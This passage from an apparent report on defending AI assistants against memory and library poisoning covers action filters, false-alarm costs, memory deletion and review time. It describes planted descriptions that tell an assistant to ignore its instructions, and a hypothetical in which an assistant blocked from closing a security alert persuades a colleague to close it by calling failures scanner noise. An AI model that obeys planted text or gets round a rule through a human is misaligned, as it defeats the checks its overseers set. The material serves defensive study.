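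Bhattarai and Vu show that if every action has to pass through a correct program, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. Persuasive wording can't affect the program because the program doesn't interpret it. They compare this approach to the parameterised queries that protect databases. Their case is an argument from design, not an experiment. In Dhuri's tests of coding agents, a filter of this kind blocked all five attempts to cross a boundary.

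Bhattarai and Vu state that the method stops forbidden actions but not bad suggestions. In the running example, a rule could prevent the assistant from closing a security alert by itself. But the assistant could still tell the colleague that the failures are scanner noise, and the colleague, who is allowed to close alerts, would close it.

### Recommended measures and the cost of protection

The experiments by Xiang, Zhou, Edemacu and their colleagues all begin with planted text already in the library. They test filters and methods of comparison, and can't show how much a company would gain from stricter permissions, a second reviewer, a limit of one entry per author or an expiry date. These are sensible recommendations, but their effect on poisoning is largely unmeasured. The guidance on memory and context poisoning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends measures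 without testing them.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a real library than in a test where half the retrieved texts are planted. Suppose a company has 2,000 saved searches, five of them with deliberately false descriptions. A detector that catches 80% of false descriptions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would flag four false descriptions and about 40 honest ones, so only one flag in 11 would be right. Automatically deleting everything flagged would remove about 40 honest descriptions along with the four false ones. A person who spent 15 minutes checking each flag would need 11 hours, and the fifth false description would still be in the library.

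Removing bad entries can also destroy useful memories. The memory-security survey describes LinEra, a system that removes a deleted source together with every memory derived from it. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the assistant summarised whole sessions, because each summary depended on many turns. The assistant's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the assistant wrote its memories from four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An organisation that expects to remove bad entries therefore has a reason to prefer memories that each draw on few sources.

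The main drawback of checking entries as people write them is the time it takes reviewers. A team that changes 40 shared descriptions a week would need about 40 minutes to read them at a minute each, or nearly seven hours to check them with the people responsible at ten minutes each. The quick reading would catch a description that told the assistant to ignore its instructions, but catching the analyst's sentence would take the slower check or a scanner list that someone kept up to date.
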